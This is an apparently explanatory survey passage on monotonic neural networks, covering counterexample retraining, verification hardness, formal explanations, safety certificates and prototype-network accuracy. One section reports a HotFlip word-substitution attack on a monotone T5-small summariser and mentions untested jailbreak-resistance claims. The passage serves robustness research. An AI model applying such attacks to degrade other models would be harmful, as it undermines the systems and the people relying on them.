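Searching for the worst pair took 48 minutes for a single constrained input, even though the network, which predicted cars' fuel economy, had only three layers of 12 units. COMET avoids this by fixing one member of the pair. Its training loop works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training point, find the worst counterexample on either side. One has lower constrained values and the highest output above the point's own. The other has higher constrained values and the lowest output below it.
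3. Give the counterexamples labels and add them to the training data. In classification, they get the training point's label. In regression, the training point and its counterexamples all get the average of the network's predictions for them.
4. Train again and repeat, for 40 rounds in the main experiments.

In the income example, a training point at €15,000 has a score of 120. Its counterexamples are €14,000, with a score of 140, and €16,000, with a score of 100. All three get a label of 120, which pushes the network to flatten the dip. But this also overwrites the outcome recorded for the training point, even if the record was correct.

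The table gives results for some of the networks. The counts are averages over three ways of splitting the data.

| Prediction | Constrained inputs | Test points with a counterexample, original network | Test counterexamples, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | Weight | 6.4% | 5.0 → 2.0 |
| Fuel economy | Weight, engine displacement, horsepower | 54.7% | 39.3 → 15.0 |
| House prices | Crime rate | 16.5% | 19.0 → 8.0 |
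| Heart disease | Blood pressure | 74.9% | 49.0 → 7.0 |
| Heart disease | Blood pressure, cholesterol | 98.9% | 60.3 → 40.3 |

These figures count any fall in the output, however small, so 98.9% doesn't mean that nearly every patient's prediction was badly wrong. Across the data sets, retraining removed 62% of test counterexamples on average. It removed all of them for one input in an income data set, but usually some remained.

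### Correcting the output

COMET deals with the remaining violations when it makes a prediction. Instead of the network's own output, it can return the upper envelope, which is the highest output for any input that is no higher in the constrained values and identical in the rest:

$$f^u(x) = \max\{\,f(x') : x'_i \le x_i \text{ for } i \in I,\ \ x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \notin I\,\}$$

In the income example, the upper envelope follows the network up to €14,000, stays at 140 points until €20,000, and then follows the network again. The lower envelope uses the lowest output at the same or a higher income, so it stays at 100 points between €10,000 and €16,000. An applicant with €15,000 therefore gets 140 points from the upper envelope and 100 from the lower. Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever envelope fits the training data better.

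The upper envelope is monotone for any network. When a constrained value rises, the maximum still covers all the earlier inputs, so it can't fall.

With several constrained inputs, the solver has to vary them jointly. Suppose it searched along each input separately and, starting from (3, 5), found the highest output at (3, 3). A search from (7, 5) would never reach (3, 3), because the two points differ in both inputs. It could therefore return a lower output for (7, 5) than for (3, 5), even though neither input is lower at (7, 5).

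The correction adds a few seconds to each prediction for networks with three layers of 12 units, and the delay grows with network size. That delay would be acceptable for a loan decision but too long for the LHCb trigger described earlier.

### Why proofs get expensive

A single pair of inputs can show that a network isn't monotone, and anyone can check the pair by running the network twice, but nobody knows a similarly short proof that works for every monotone network. Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete, and credits the result to earlier work on extracted rules. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can check all such networks in time polynomial in their size.

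Wurm's proof turns a logical formula into a network $g$ with outputs between 0 and 1. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, $g$ is zero everywhere. If some assignment does, $g$ reaches 1 at the corresponding input. Adding one more input $t$, between 0 and 1, gives the network

$$M(z, t) = \text{ReLU}\big(g(z) - t\big)$$

If $g$ is always zero, then $M$ is too, so $M$ is monotone. If $g(z) = 1$ for some $z$, then $M$ falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ rises from 0 to 1. A fast way to check monotonicity would therefore also be a fast way to check whether a formula can be satisfied, which is the standard example of a problem with no known fast method.

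This worst-case result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' four-second proofs for small networks. For networks with sigmoid activations, Wurm shows that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether statements about polynomials hold for all real numbers. Liu and colleagues can handle such activations by bounding their slopes with step functions, but these bounds may be so loose that a monotone network fails the test.

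Built-in monotonicity needs no such search, and it can make other proofs cheaper. For example, running a monotone network at the lowest and highest corners of a range of inputs gives its lowest and highest outputs there. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, extend this to functions that aren't monotone by subtracting one monotone network from another:

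$$\Phi_+(\underline{x}) - \Phi_-(\overline{x}) \ \le\ \Phi_+(x) - \Phi_-(x)\ \le\ \Phi_+(\overline{x}) - \Phi_-(\underline{x})$$

where $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ are the lowest and highest corners. The income function has this form, with $x$ as the first part and the two ReLU terms as the second. For incomes from €10,000 to €20,000, the formula limits the score to between 40 and 200 points, while the true range is 100 to 140. Fingerhut and colleagues train their networks to make such limits tighter. The method bounds the output without proving a direction, so it doesn't replace the search for an ordinary network's smallest slope.

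### Checking the guarantee and retraining

An auditor can check a network built with non-negative weights by confirming that no weight is negative and that its activation functions never decrease. To check a network certified by Liu and colleagues' method, the auditor needs the weights, a solver and the range of inputs that the proof covers. The proof doesn't cover an applicant whose income lies outside that range. Someone who can only submit applications and see the scores can find violations but can't rule them out, whichever method the lender used.

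COMET guarantees monotonicity only for the network and the solver together. An auditor who tested the network alone would find violations, so they would have to confirm that the lender's system applies the solver's correction to every prediction. Sivaraman and colleagues write that there appears to be no compact way to represent the corrected function, so the auditor has no simpler model to inspect.

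A lender that retrains its network on new data has to repeat Liu and colleagues' proof, and possibly the whole training loop, because the old proof applies only to the old weights. Some lenders might also estimate uncertainty by running a network many times with random units switched off, and Tan argues that each of these altered networks must be monotone too. A proof for the full network doesn't cover them, because switching off a unit can remove a positive contribution that was outweighing a negative one. Non-negative weights rule out negative contributions, so the guarantee still holds after retraining or when units are switched off. COMET's correction also needs no new proof after retraining, because it searches the current network for every prediction, but that search adds computation each time.

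## What a guaranteed direction explains about a decision

A monotone model guarantees which direction its output can move when an input rises, but a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know which facts produced the decision or which changes would have altered it. An algorithm by Marques-Silva and colleagues uses the guaranteed direction to find both by running the model a few times.

### Finding the facts that guarantee a decision

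The algorithm finds one abductive explanation, a set of facts that guarantees the decision with none to spare. It needs to know the lowest and highest value that each input can take, and the classes must have an order, such as refusal below approval. It starts with two identical copies of the applicant, a low copy and a high copy, and goes through the inputs one at a time:

1. Set the input to its lowest value in the low copy and to its highest value in the high copy.
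2. Run the model on both copies.
3. If both copies get the same class, leave the input at its extremes. If the classes differ, restore the applicant's actual value in both copies and add the input to the explanation.

Suppose a lender uses three inputs from 0 to 10 and approves an application when their sum is at least 12. An applicant with the values (9, 6, 4) has a sum of 19 and gets the loan. The table shows what happens if the algorithm tests the inputs in order.

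| Input tested | Low copy | High copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 6, 4), sum 10, refusal | (10, 6, 4), sum 20, approval | Keep first = 9 |
| Second | (9, 0, 4), sum 13, approval | (9, 10, 4), sum 23, approval | Leave free |
| Third | (9, 0, 0), sum 9, refusal | (9, 10, 10), sum 29, approval | Keep third = 4 |

The explanation is that the first input is 9 and the third is 4. These two facts guarantee approval, because the sum is at least 13 whatever the second input is.

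Two runs are enough for each input because a monotone model reaches its lowest and highest outputs at the corners of a range. If the two copies get the same class, so does everyone who shares the fixed values. The explanation also has no redundant inputs. The algorithm keeps an input fixed only if freeing it along with those already free would allow a different class. Later steps can only free more inputs, so the different class remains possible.

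Approval is the highest class here, so the explanation applies to everyone whose first input is at least 9 and whose third is at least 4. That includes someone with (10, 0, 4), even though this person and the original applicant are incomparable and we couldn't infer this person's decision from the direction alone.

### What the explanation costs

The algorithm runs the model twice for each input, or 6 times in the example and 56 times for the loan data mentioned earlier, which has 28 inputs. For an ordinary network, checking the extremes would prove nothing about the values in between. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the usual alternative, which uses a verifier to check, for one set of fixed inputs after another, whether any values of the free inputs could change the prediction. The paper's definition limits the free inputs to values within a set distance of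 the actual ones, whereas the algorithm for monotone models lets them take any permitted value. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), formal explanation did not scale to neural networks in practice, though it did for monotonic classifiers and several other families.

Much of this saving comes from work the designers have already done to build monotonicity into the network or prove it afterwards. The algorithm doesn't need the weights, so an applicant who could submit test applications could run it without the lender's help. But they would have to trust the lender's claim that the model is monotone.

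### Several correct explanations

The order of testing can change the explanation. If the algorithm tests the third input first, the low copy is (9, 6, 0), which sums to 15, so the algorithm leaves that input free. It then has to keep the other two, because (0, 6, 0) and (9, 0, 0) both lead to refusal. The explanation is now that the first input is 9 and the second is 6.

Both explanations are correct, but a reader who sees only one could misunderstand it. Someone told about the first and third inputs might conclude that the second is irrelevant, although it would secure the loan if the third fell to 0. A lender could also choose an order that keeps an input it would rather not discuss out of the explanation. In this case the lender couldn't hide the first input, because the other two add up to only 10, so every explanation has to include the first.

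An explanation from which no input can be dropped isn't always the shortest one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a function that returns 1 if $x_1$ is 1, or if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1. When all three inputs are 1, $x_1 = 1$ is an explanation by itself. But if the algorithm tests $x_1$ first, it drops $x_1$ because the other two inputs suffice, and returns the longer explanation $x_2 = x_3 = 1$. In experiments on ordinary neural networks, *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that a shortest explanation was much harder to compute than one from which nothing can be dropped.

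The explanation also depends on which values the inputs can take. If the third input in the loan example could never fall below 3, the first input alone would guarantee approval, because the sum would be at least 9 + 0 + 3 = 12. Marques-Silva notes that some inputs may be impossible for a model, and methods that account for this are a separate line of research. If an algorithm also considers impossible applicants, its explanation is still sufficient but may be longer than necessary.

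### Why every input has to be monotone

A single unconstrained input can make the algorithm's answer wrong. Suppose the lender instead adds the first input, the second input and the distance of the third from 5, and approves if the total is at least 12. An applicant with inputs (4, 4, 10) has a total of 13. If the algorithm starts with the third input, it computes a total of 13 at both extremes, 0 and 10, and so leaves that input free. But a value of 5 would give a total of 8, and the lender would refuse the applicant.

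One safe remedy is to leave every unconstrained input at its actual value and test only the constrained ones. The resulting explanation is sufficient, but it may contain many unnecessary facts. The network that Liu and colleagues certified for the loan data had only 5 constrained inputs out of 28, so every explanation would include at least 23 facts.

Marques-Silva and colleagues conjecture that explanations can be computed this efficiently only if the model is monotone in every input, and they leave partial monotonicity to future research. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls monotonicity the most important assumption behind computing logic-based explanations. That is too strong as a general statement, because efficient algorithms also exist for explaining decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, which need not be monotone.

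### What would have to change

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that could change the decision if they took other values. The applicant with (9, 6, 4) has two. Lowering the first input to 0 would reduce the sum to 10 and cause a refusal, so the first input is one by itself. Neither of the other inputs could cause a refusal alone, but lowering both to 0 would reduce the sum to 9, so together they form the second explanation.

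Marques-Silva and colleagues find contrastive explanations by reversing the procedure. They start with every input free, so the low copy is (0, 0, 0) and the high copy is (10, 10, 10), and then fix the inputs one at a time. If fixing an input gives both copies the same class, the algorithm frees it again and adds it to the explanation. Fixing the first input at 9 still allows both decisions, so it stays fixed. Fixing the second at 6 as well would guarantee approval, so the algorithm frees the second input and adds it to the explanation. The same happens with the third.

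The two kinds of explanation determine each other. Every abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that includes at least one from each contrastive explanation, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. In the loan example, the contrastive explanations are {first} and {second, third}. Choosing one input from each gives {first, second} and {first, third}, the two abductive explanations found above.

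Contrastive explanations can help the student who got a C and learned only that a better exam would not have lowered the grade. In the grade classifier described earlier, the quiz counts for 30% of the weighted average, the exam for 60% and the homework for 10%. A C needs a score of at least 5 and a B at least 7. Suppose the student got 6 on the quiz, 5 on the exam and 6 on the homework, with no project, for a score of 5.4. The only abductive explanation is the complete list of marks, because changing any one of them could produce another grade. Explanations are more likely to need every mark for middle grades, which require the score to be neither too low nor too high.

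Each mark is therefore a contrastive explanation by itself, but the definition asks only for a different grade, not a better one. The homework mark qualifies because a 0 would have led to a D. A student who wants a better grade should test only the highest values:

- A perfect quiz would give a score of 6.6, and perfect homework 5.8, which are both still a C.
- A perfect exam would give 8.4, which is a B.
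- A perfect project would replace the average with 10, which is an A.

Monotonicity also makes it easy to find the exam mark that would be needed. The grade never falls as the exam mark rises, so a search can repeatedly halve the range between 5 and 10. The lowest whole mark that would be enough is 8.

### Tests of the algorithm

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their program, MonoXP, with Anchor, a popular method that explains a prediction by running the model on many altered inputs. They tested both on a decision tree that predicts bankruptcy risk and on a set of rules trained on PimaMono, a monotone subset of a diabetes data set. The last column gives the share of cases in which some other input matched Anchor's explanation but got a different prediction.

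| Data | Cases | Model runs, Anchor | Model runs, MonoXP | Inputs per explanation, Anchor | Inputs per explanation, MonoXP | Anchor explanations with an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy risk | 39 | 1,217 | 24 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 64.1% |
| PimaMono | 69 | 2,967 | 16 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 18.8% |

So the guarantee did not require longer explanations. The last column looks worse for Anchor than it is, because one exception anywhere in the input space counts against Anchor, however unlikely that input is. Both models were also small, and the researchers had to drop one case from the bankruptcy data to make them monotone.

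The only neural network tested predicted cars' fuel economy and used COMET, the tool described earlier, to correct its output. Abductive explanations contained 1.49 inputs on average, and contrastive ones contained 1.02. Finding all the explanations took 106 seconds per car, and COMET's slow predictions accounted for 99.99% of that time.

MonoXP lists every explanation by using a logic solver to divide the inputs into fixed and free. It runs the model twice to check whether the fixed inputs guarantee the class. If they do, it reduces them to an abductive explanation. Otherwise, it reduces the free inputs to a contrastive one. It then adds a rule that prevents repeats and has the solver find another division, continuing until none is left.

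This was fast in the experiments, but the number of explanations can be very large. If a model approves applicants who meet at least 10 of 20 criteria, someone who meets all 20 has 184,756 abductive explanations, one for each choice of ten. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a prediction has more than half as many explanations as the model has inputs is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

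### Certifying a whole range of inputs

The same reasoning about extremes can prove that a system stays safe over time. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) consider systems such as road networks, where more traffic now never means less traffic later. They assume that if a state is unsafe, any state with values at least as high is unsafe too.

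Their proof uses a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that is low for all starting states and high for all unsafe ones. If $B$ can never rise above some limit δ between the two, the system never becomes unsafe. Alavi and colleagues train a monotone network to compute $B$ and divide the possible states into boxes. In the simplest version, they check one condition for each box:

$$B(\underline{x}) \le \delta \ \Rightarrow\ B\big(f(\overline{x}, \overline{u})\big) \le \delta$$

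where $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ are the box's lowest and highest corners, $f$ gives the next state, and $\overline{u}$ is the largest disturbance. (If the disturbances are also divided into boxes, the check covers the highest corner of each.) Take any state $x$ in the box with $B(x) \le \delta$. The lowest corner is no higher than $x$, so $B$ is at most δ there too. The condition then limits $B$ for the state that follows the highest corner, and the state that follows $x$ can't be higher than that one.

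Suppose a water tank loses a fifth of its contents every hour and gains up to 1 metre of rain. The water starts at 2 metres or less, and the tank overflows at 8. Let $B$ be the water level and δ be 5.9 metres, and divide the levels into two boxes, 0 to 6 and 6 to 10. The highest level in the lower box is 6 metres, so the next level is at most 0.8 × 6 + 1 = 5.8 metres, which is below δ, and the condition holds. The upper box needs no check because all its levels are above δ. The tank therefore never overflows. The check would fail with a single box from 0 to 10, because the level after 10 metres could be 9, even though the tank is just as safe.

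A failed check may therefore only mean that the boxes are too large. In a traffic example with two variables, the method failed with four boxes but succeeded with 103,000. The method can also look several steps ahead, which reduces the need for small boxes. With this option, Alavi and colleagues certified a simulated motorway with 1,000 variables in about nine minutes, using 151,001 queries to the simulator. Trying every combination of two values per variable would take $2^{1000}$ queries. They proved that the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables, but the proof assumes that the number of boxes stays the same.

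The network that computes $B$ is a Max-Monotone Network, a variant of Sill's min-max network. It adds the largest input to the group maxima and passes each of these numbers through a small monotone network before taking the minimum. It can approximate any monotone function with bounded slopes. In two tests, networks of similar size that used Sill's original design or ordinary non-negative weights failed to produce a certificate within 12 hours. Alavi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how well the networks train, not in what they can represent.

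The proof covers every state in the boxes, but it depends on the real system being monotone. The method assumes this based on prior knowledge, such as the physics of traffic, and doesn't test it.

### When the inputs are learned features

The explanations so far are useful only if the reader understands the inputs in the same way the model uses them, which is the third premise of the argument for monotonic networks. An exam mark usually meets this condition, but a feature the network has learned may not.

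MonoNet, by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, is monotone only in learned features. Unconstrained layers turn the inputs into a few features, and layers with positive weights turn those features into the outputs. To allow decreasing effects, the network multiplies each feature $i$ by a number $\alpha_i$ before the monotone layers and each output $j$ by a number $\beta_j$ after them. The effect of feature $i$ on output $j$ then has the sign of $\alpha_i\beta_j$.

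Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez write that each feature can have any direction for each output, but this is true only with a single output. If one feature raises the scores of both class A and class B, then $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ have the same sign, and no other feature can raise one score and lower the other.

Ranking the training examples by a feature's value and comparing the top with the bottom can show what the feature means. One network used three features to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. For one of them, the top of the ranking was mostly women who had never married, and the bottom was mostly married men. The predicted chance of a high income falls as this feature rises.

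That direction is certain, but a reader can learn little from it about any one fact. The feature combines sex and marital status, and the unconstrained layers could make the effect of marriage depend on anything else in the data. In a network that recognises poisonous mushrooms, the bottom of one ranking combined a bulbous root, a pink stalk and a particular growth pattern, a combination that is even harder to name. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez accept in a later version of the work that readers have to interpret the features post hoc, and present MonoNet as a compromise between the two approaches.

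Another of their networks misread a handwritten 5 as a 3. They looked for a feature that raises the score for 3, then an image filter that raises that feature, and finally the part of the image that activated the filter. Each step was valid whatever the values of the other features, because the direction was guaranteed. But they warn that changing that part of the image would have unpredictable results, since the network isn't monotone in the pixels.

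The last layer of an ordinary deep network is already monotone in the features it receives, because a weighted sum always moves in the same direction when a given feature rises. Monotonicity in learned features is therefore easy to get and can't be enough to make a model interpretable.

The weighted sum at the end of a prototype network has the same property. In ProtoPNet, the sparrow score rises as the image becomes more similar to any sparrow prototype with a positive weight. This is why Soria and colleagues could find the worst case for their Abductive Latent Explanations at the extremes of the permitted scores. But the reader still has to know what the prototype represents, and the experiments described earlier show that its picture often doesn't make that clear.

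When classes share prototypes, knowing whether a class's score will rise or fall isn't enough to tell whether the model will predict that class. Suppose a PIP-Net prototype has a weight of 1 for sparrow and 3 for wren. If the prototype's presence score rises by 0.5, the sparrow score rises by 0.5 and the wren score by 1.5. The prediction may then change from sparrow to wren, even though the sparrow score rose.

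A monotonicity constraint can also change which features a network learns. In *MonoCon*, Gokhale (2025) attached a small monotone network to a pretrained image encoder and trained the two together. For images from 100 classes, 14 dimensions captured 99% of the variation in the resulting features, compared with 78 when the added network was unconstrained and 125 without the added network. The features formed separate groups whose members rose and fell together. Gokhale aimed to save storage and computing time, and people can't necessarily understand a compact set of features.

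### A language model with monotone parts

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, start from the idea that more evidence should not weaken a conclusion, and a more serious warning should not make a response less cautious. They built monotonicity into parts of T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters, and trained it to summarise news articles.

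The model alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different words, and feed-forward layers, which process the vector for each word separately. Only the feed-forward layers, which hold about 40% of the adjustable numbers, became monotone. Each computes

$$F(h) = h + A^{\dagger} g(Ah)$$

where $h$ is the vector for one word. Multiplying by the fixed matrix $A$ gives the word's scores on several directions that are supposed to be meaningful, for instance directions learned from pairs of prompts in which one makes a stronger claim. The network $g$ has non-negative weights, and $A^{\dagger}$ converts its output back into a vector. If the scores before the layer are $s$, the scores after it are $s + g(s)$, so a rise in one score never lowers any score after the layer.

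To test robustness, Cooper and colleagues used an attack called HotFlip, which replaces up to five words or word fragments in an article. It uses the gradient to choose replacements that should increase the model's loss. An attack succeeded if the loss rose by more than 10%. The last column shows the quality of the summaries as ROUGE-L scores, which are based on how many words appear in the same order in the model's summary and a reference summary.

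| Model | Successful attacks | Average rise in loss | ROUGE-L without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 69% | 21.3% | 26.6 |
| Trained further, no constraint | 63% | 16.2% | 25.0 |
| Trained further, monotone feed-forward layers | 19% | 5.2% | 24.2 |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, because those models had the same further training apart from adjustments for the constraint. The constraint reduced successful attacks from 63% to 19%, while summary quality fell by about 3%. The drop in quality was similar on a second collection of articles, and both drops were small enough to be due to chance.

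The gain in robustness is large, but it may be specific to this kind of attack. Cooper and colleagues suggest that monotone layers push some units into a range where their slope is nearly zero, which weakens the gradients that HotFlip relies on. If so, the same harmful replacements might still exist but be harder for HotFlip to find. Testing the monotone model on the replacements found for the unconstrained one would help settle this. A second attack, which added the same few words to every article, hardly affected any of the models. Cooper and colleagues also claim better resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but they report no test of this.

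Repeating HotFlip with two more random seeds gave identical results. This adds little evidence, because all three runs used the same trained models and HotFlip's choices, as described, involve no randomness.

Cooper and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is monotone. The attention layers and the normalisation steps, which rescale each vector, can still reverse the effect of any score. For example, rescaling (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Raising the 3 to 7.5 before rescaling gives about (0.88, 0.47), so the second number falls even though only the first was raised.

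Words have no natural order, so replacing "mild" with "severe" doesn't increase an input the way raising income does. The change might raise the model's severity score, but nothing guarantees that. Even if the score rose, the model could still produce a summary that makes a drug's side effects sound less serious.

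## What the constraints cost in accuracy

The accuracy lost to a constraint is the difference in accuracy between networks with and without it that are otherwise alike. For prototype networks, this comparison requires the same backbone, pretraining, photographs and cropping for both networks, equal effort in choosing their settings, and several training runs of each. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions, and failing to meet just one can change the result by more than the prototypes do.

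### How comparisons go wrong

For their main results, Chen and colleagues cropped each photograph to the bird. With a VGG19 backbone, ProtoPNet classified 78.0% of the cropped test photographs correctly, compared with 72.7% of the full photographs. Cropping raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points with DenseNet121 and 4.4 with DenseNet161.

Pretraining can matter even more. ProtoPNet used backbones pretrained on ImageNet, while Nauta and colleagues gave ProtoTree one pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. On full photographs, ProtoPNet reaches 70% to 75% across five ImageNet backbones and 81.1% with the iNaturalist backbone, close to ProtoTree's 82.2%.

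Researchers can also inflate a result by training many networks and reporting the one that does best on the test photographs, because its score is partly luck. They can avoid this by using a separate validation set to choose the network. In *This Looks Better than That*, choosing on the test set added 0.2 to 2.1 points. Carmichael and colleagues, who average most of their results over ten runs, imply that the original ProtoPNet code had no validation step.

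Even a fair comparison can't reliably detect very small differences in accuracy. The bird collection has about 5,800 test photographs, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

### ProtoPNet's original results

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that used the same backbones and cropped photographs. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, in per cent.

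| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet did better with the two weakest backbones and worse with the other four. The standard deviation across runs was at most 0.4 points, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain most of these differences.

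Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, which Chen and colleagues describe as on par with some of the best deep models. But three ordinary networks would probably also be more accurate combined than alone, so this result doesn't show that prototypes don't reduce accuracy. On full photographs, single ProtoPNets reached 72.7% to 75.7%, and three combined reached 80.8%.

### What tuning can do

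*This Looks Better than That* examines whether later prototype networks improved because of their new designs or because their designers chose better settings. It introduces ProtoPNeXt, a framework for combining parts of different prototype networks and tuning them all in the same way. An automatic search uses the results so far to predict which settings to try next. Each search could use four graphics processors for three days.

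The table compares the best networks from these searches with published results on full bird photographs. All figures are percentages. The VGG and DenseNet headings appear to be swapped in the paper's main table, because its other tables give the same figures under the opposite headings. This table follows those other tables.

| Backbone | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | Deformable ProtoPNet | ProtoPNeXt, chosen on validation set | ProtoPNeXt, chosen on test set |
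|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| VGG19 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 76.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| ResNet34 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| ResNet50 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 78.2 | 74.0 | 78.9 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| DenseNet161 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 80.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 |

Much of the improvement over ProtoPNet came from replacing distance with cosine similarity. On every backbone, the first settings tried with cosine similarity beat the best settings the search found with distance. Movable prototypes made little difference within the ProtoPNeXt framework, but Deformable ProtoPNet, which uses them, still has higher published accuracy on four of the six backbones, even when ProtoPNeXt's network is chosen by its test-set accuracy. Tuning therefore explains much of the progress, but perhaps not all of it.

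The comparison with ordinary networks is less fair than the comparison between prototype networks. ProtoPNeXt's networks, chosen on the validation set, beat the ordinary ones on four backbones and lost on two, by 1.6 and 2.7 points. But the searches covered three versions of the prototype network and no ordinary network. The ordinary VGG16 might also have gained 3.5 points with 12 days of tuning. The comparison behind the 7.7-point lead with ResNet50 is fair only if the ordinary network had the same iNaturalist pretraining.

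The same doubt applies to newer designs. Lin and Wright report 81.6% for their attention-based network with DenseNet161, compared with 76.1% for ProtoPNet. A tuned ProtoPNet reaches 80.7% with that backbone in the table above, so the new design may account for only a small part of the gain. Their main results lack error bars and a comparison with an ordinary network. With their penalty for activating on the background, accuracy was slightly higher, at 81.7%.

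ProtoPNeXt also tests more directly whether better prototypes reduce accuracy. A second set of searches maximised accuracy multiplied by a prototype score, which averages consistency, stability and a measure that is higher for models with fewer prototypes. With ResNet50 and ordinary prototypes, the score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 while accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 86.2%. Across three backbones and two kinds of prototype, the score rose by 2.8 to 15.9 points and accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 points.

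This shows that researchers can often improve these scores with almost no loss of accuracy. People may not understand the resulting explanations any better, though, because the scores measure only some of what makes a prototype interpretable.

### Better backbones and larger collections

A prototype network may owe its accuracy to a good backbone, so the useful measure is the difference in accuracy between it and an ordinary network with the same backbone. Janusz and colleagues make this comparison for ProtoQuant, which learns its prototypes on a frozen backbone. Their figures for the other networks come partly from earlier papers, so the training procedures may differ. All figures are percentages.

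| Backbone | Network | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 84.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 92.8 |
| | PIP-Net | 82.0 | 86.5 | – | – |
| | ProtoQuant | 82.5 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 95.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Ordinary | 88.4 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 97.1 |
| | PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| | LucidPPN | 81.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 | 95.0 |
| | ProtoQuant | 87.6 | 92.6 | 91.2 | 97.0 |
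| DeiT-Small | Ordinary | 86.9 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 96.4 |
| | ProtoViT | 85.4 | 91.8 | – | – |
| | ProtoQuant | 86.9 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 95.0 |

A better backbone can make PIP-Net more accurate yet leave it further behind an ordinary network. When ConvNeXt-Tiny replaced ResNet50, PIP-Net's accuracy on birds rose by 2.3 points, but the ordinary network's rose by 3.9, so the gap grew from 2.5 points to 4.1.

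ProtoQuant's accuracy is much closer to the ordinary network's. Over the twelve comparisons, it was lower in seven, higher in three and equal in two, with an average loss of about a quarter of a point. ProtoViT lost 1.5 points on birds and gained 1.9 on cars.

Prototype networks have long struggled with ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals. The next table compares the ImageNet results of ProtoQuant and InfoDisent, which both leave the backbone frozen.

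| Backbone | Ordinary network | InfoDisent | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.9 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 80.1 |

ProtoQuant loses 3.0 points of accuracy with ResNet50 and about 1.3 and 0.6 with the other two backbones. The 0.6 loss is for ViT-B/16, whose baseline is slightly weaker than usual because Janusz and colleagues changed how it combines patches to match ProtoQuant. Compared with the standard ViT-B/16, which scores 81.1%, ProtoQuant loses 0.9 points. These results are good evidence that prototypes can work on a large, general dataset, though they reduce accuracy on every backbone.

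*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) uses no prototypes. It adds a small network to a frozen DINOv2 backbone and limits that network to 50 features, with each class using five of them. The model correctly classified 88.3% of full bird photographs and 94.0% of cars, averaged over five runs. A linear probe, a single layer trained on the same frozen backbone, reached 87.9% and 91.7%.

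That comparison favours the constrained network, because the probe has no additional layers to adapt the features to birds or cars. Zimmermann and colleagues note that their probe does worse than the one in the original DINOv2 work, which used a different procedure. But their network also beat an unconstrained version of itself, which reached 78.1% on birds. They suggest that penalising scattered activations helps by concentrating the features on the bird.

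The choice of backbone affected accuracy far more than the constraint did. With the same method, accuracy on birds was 37.1% with the original DINO and 83.4%, 88.3% and 86.5% with the small, medium and large versions of DINOv2. A larger backbone is not always better for an interpretable network that relies on patches.

### Short explanations and altered photographs

ProtoQuant's accuracy depends on how many prototypes each class may use. With ConvNeXt-Tiny and all its prototypes, it reached 87.8% on birds. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten prototypes with the largest weights for each class, accuracy fell to 67.2%, but further training raised it to 86.1%. Making the explanations readable in this way therefore lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points, in addition to the small gap between the full version and the ordinary network.

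The most accurate prototypes are not necessarily the clearest. Purity measures whether a prototype's strongest patches show the same body part. ProtoQuant's purity was 0.47, while PIP-Net's was 0.92. PIP-Net's larger grid makes its patches smaller, which probably helps its purity. With the 7 by 7 grid that ProtoQuant uses, PIP-Net scored only 0.35. These figures don't establish a trade-off between purity and accuracy, but they are a reason not to assume that ProtoQuant matches PIP-Net's clarity with a smaller loss of accuracy.

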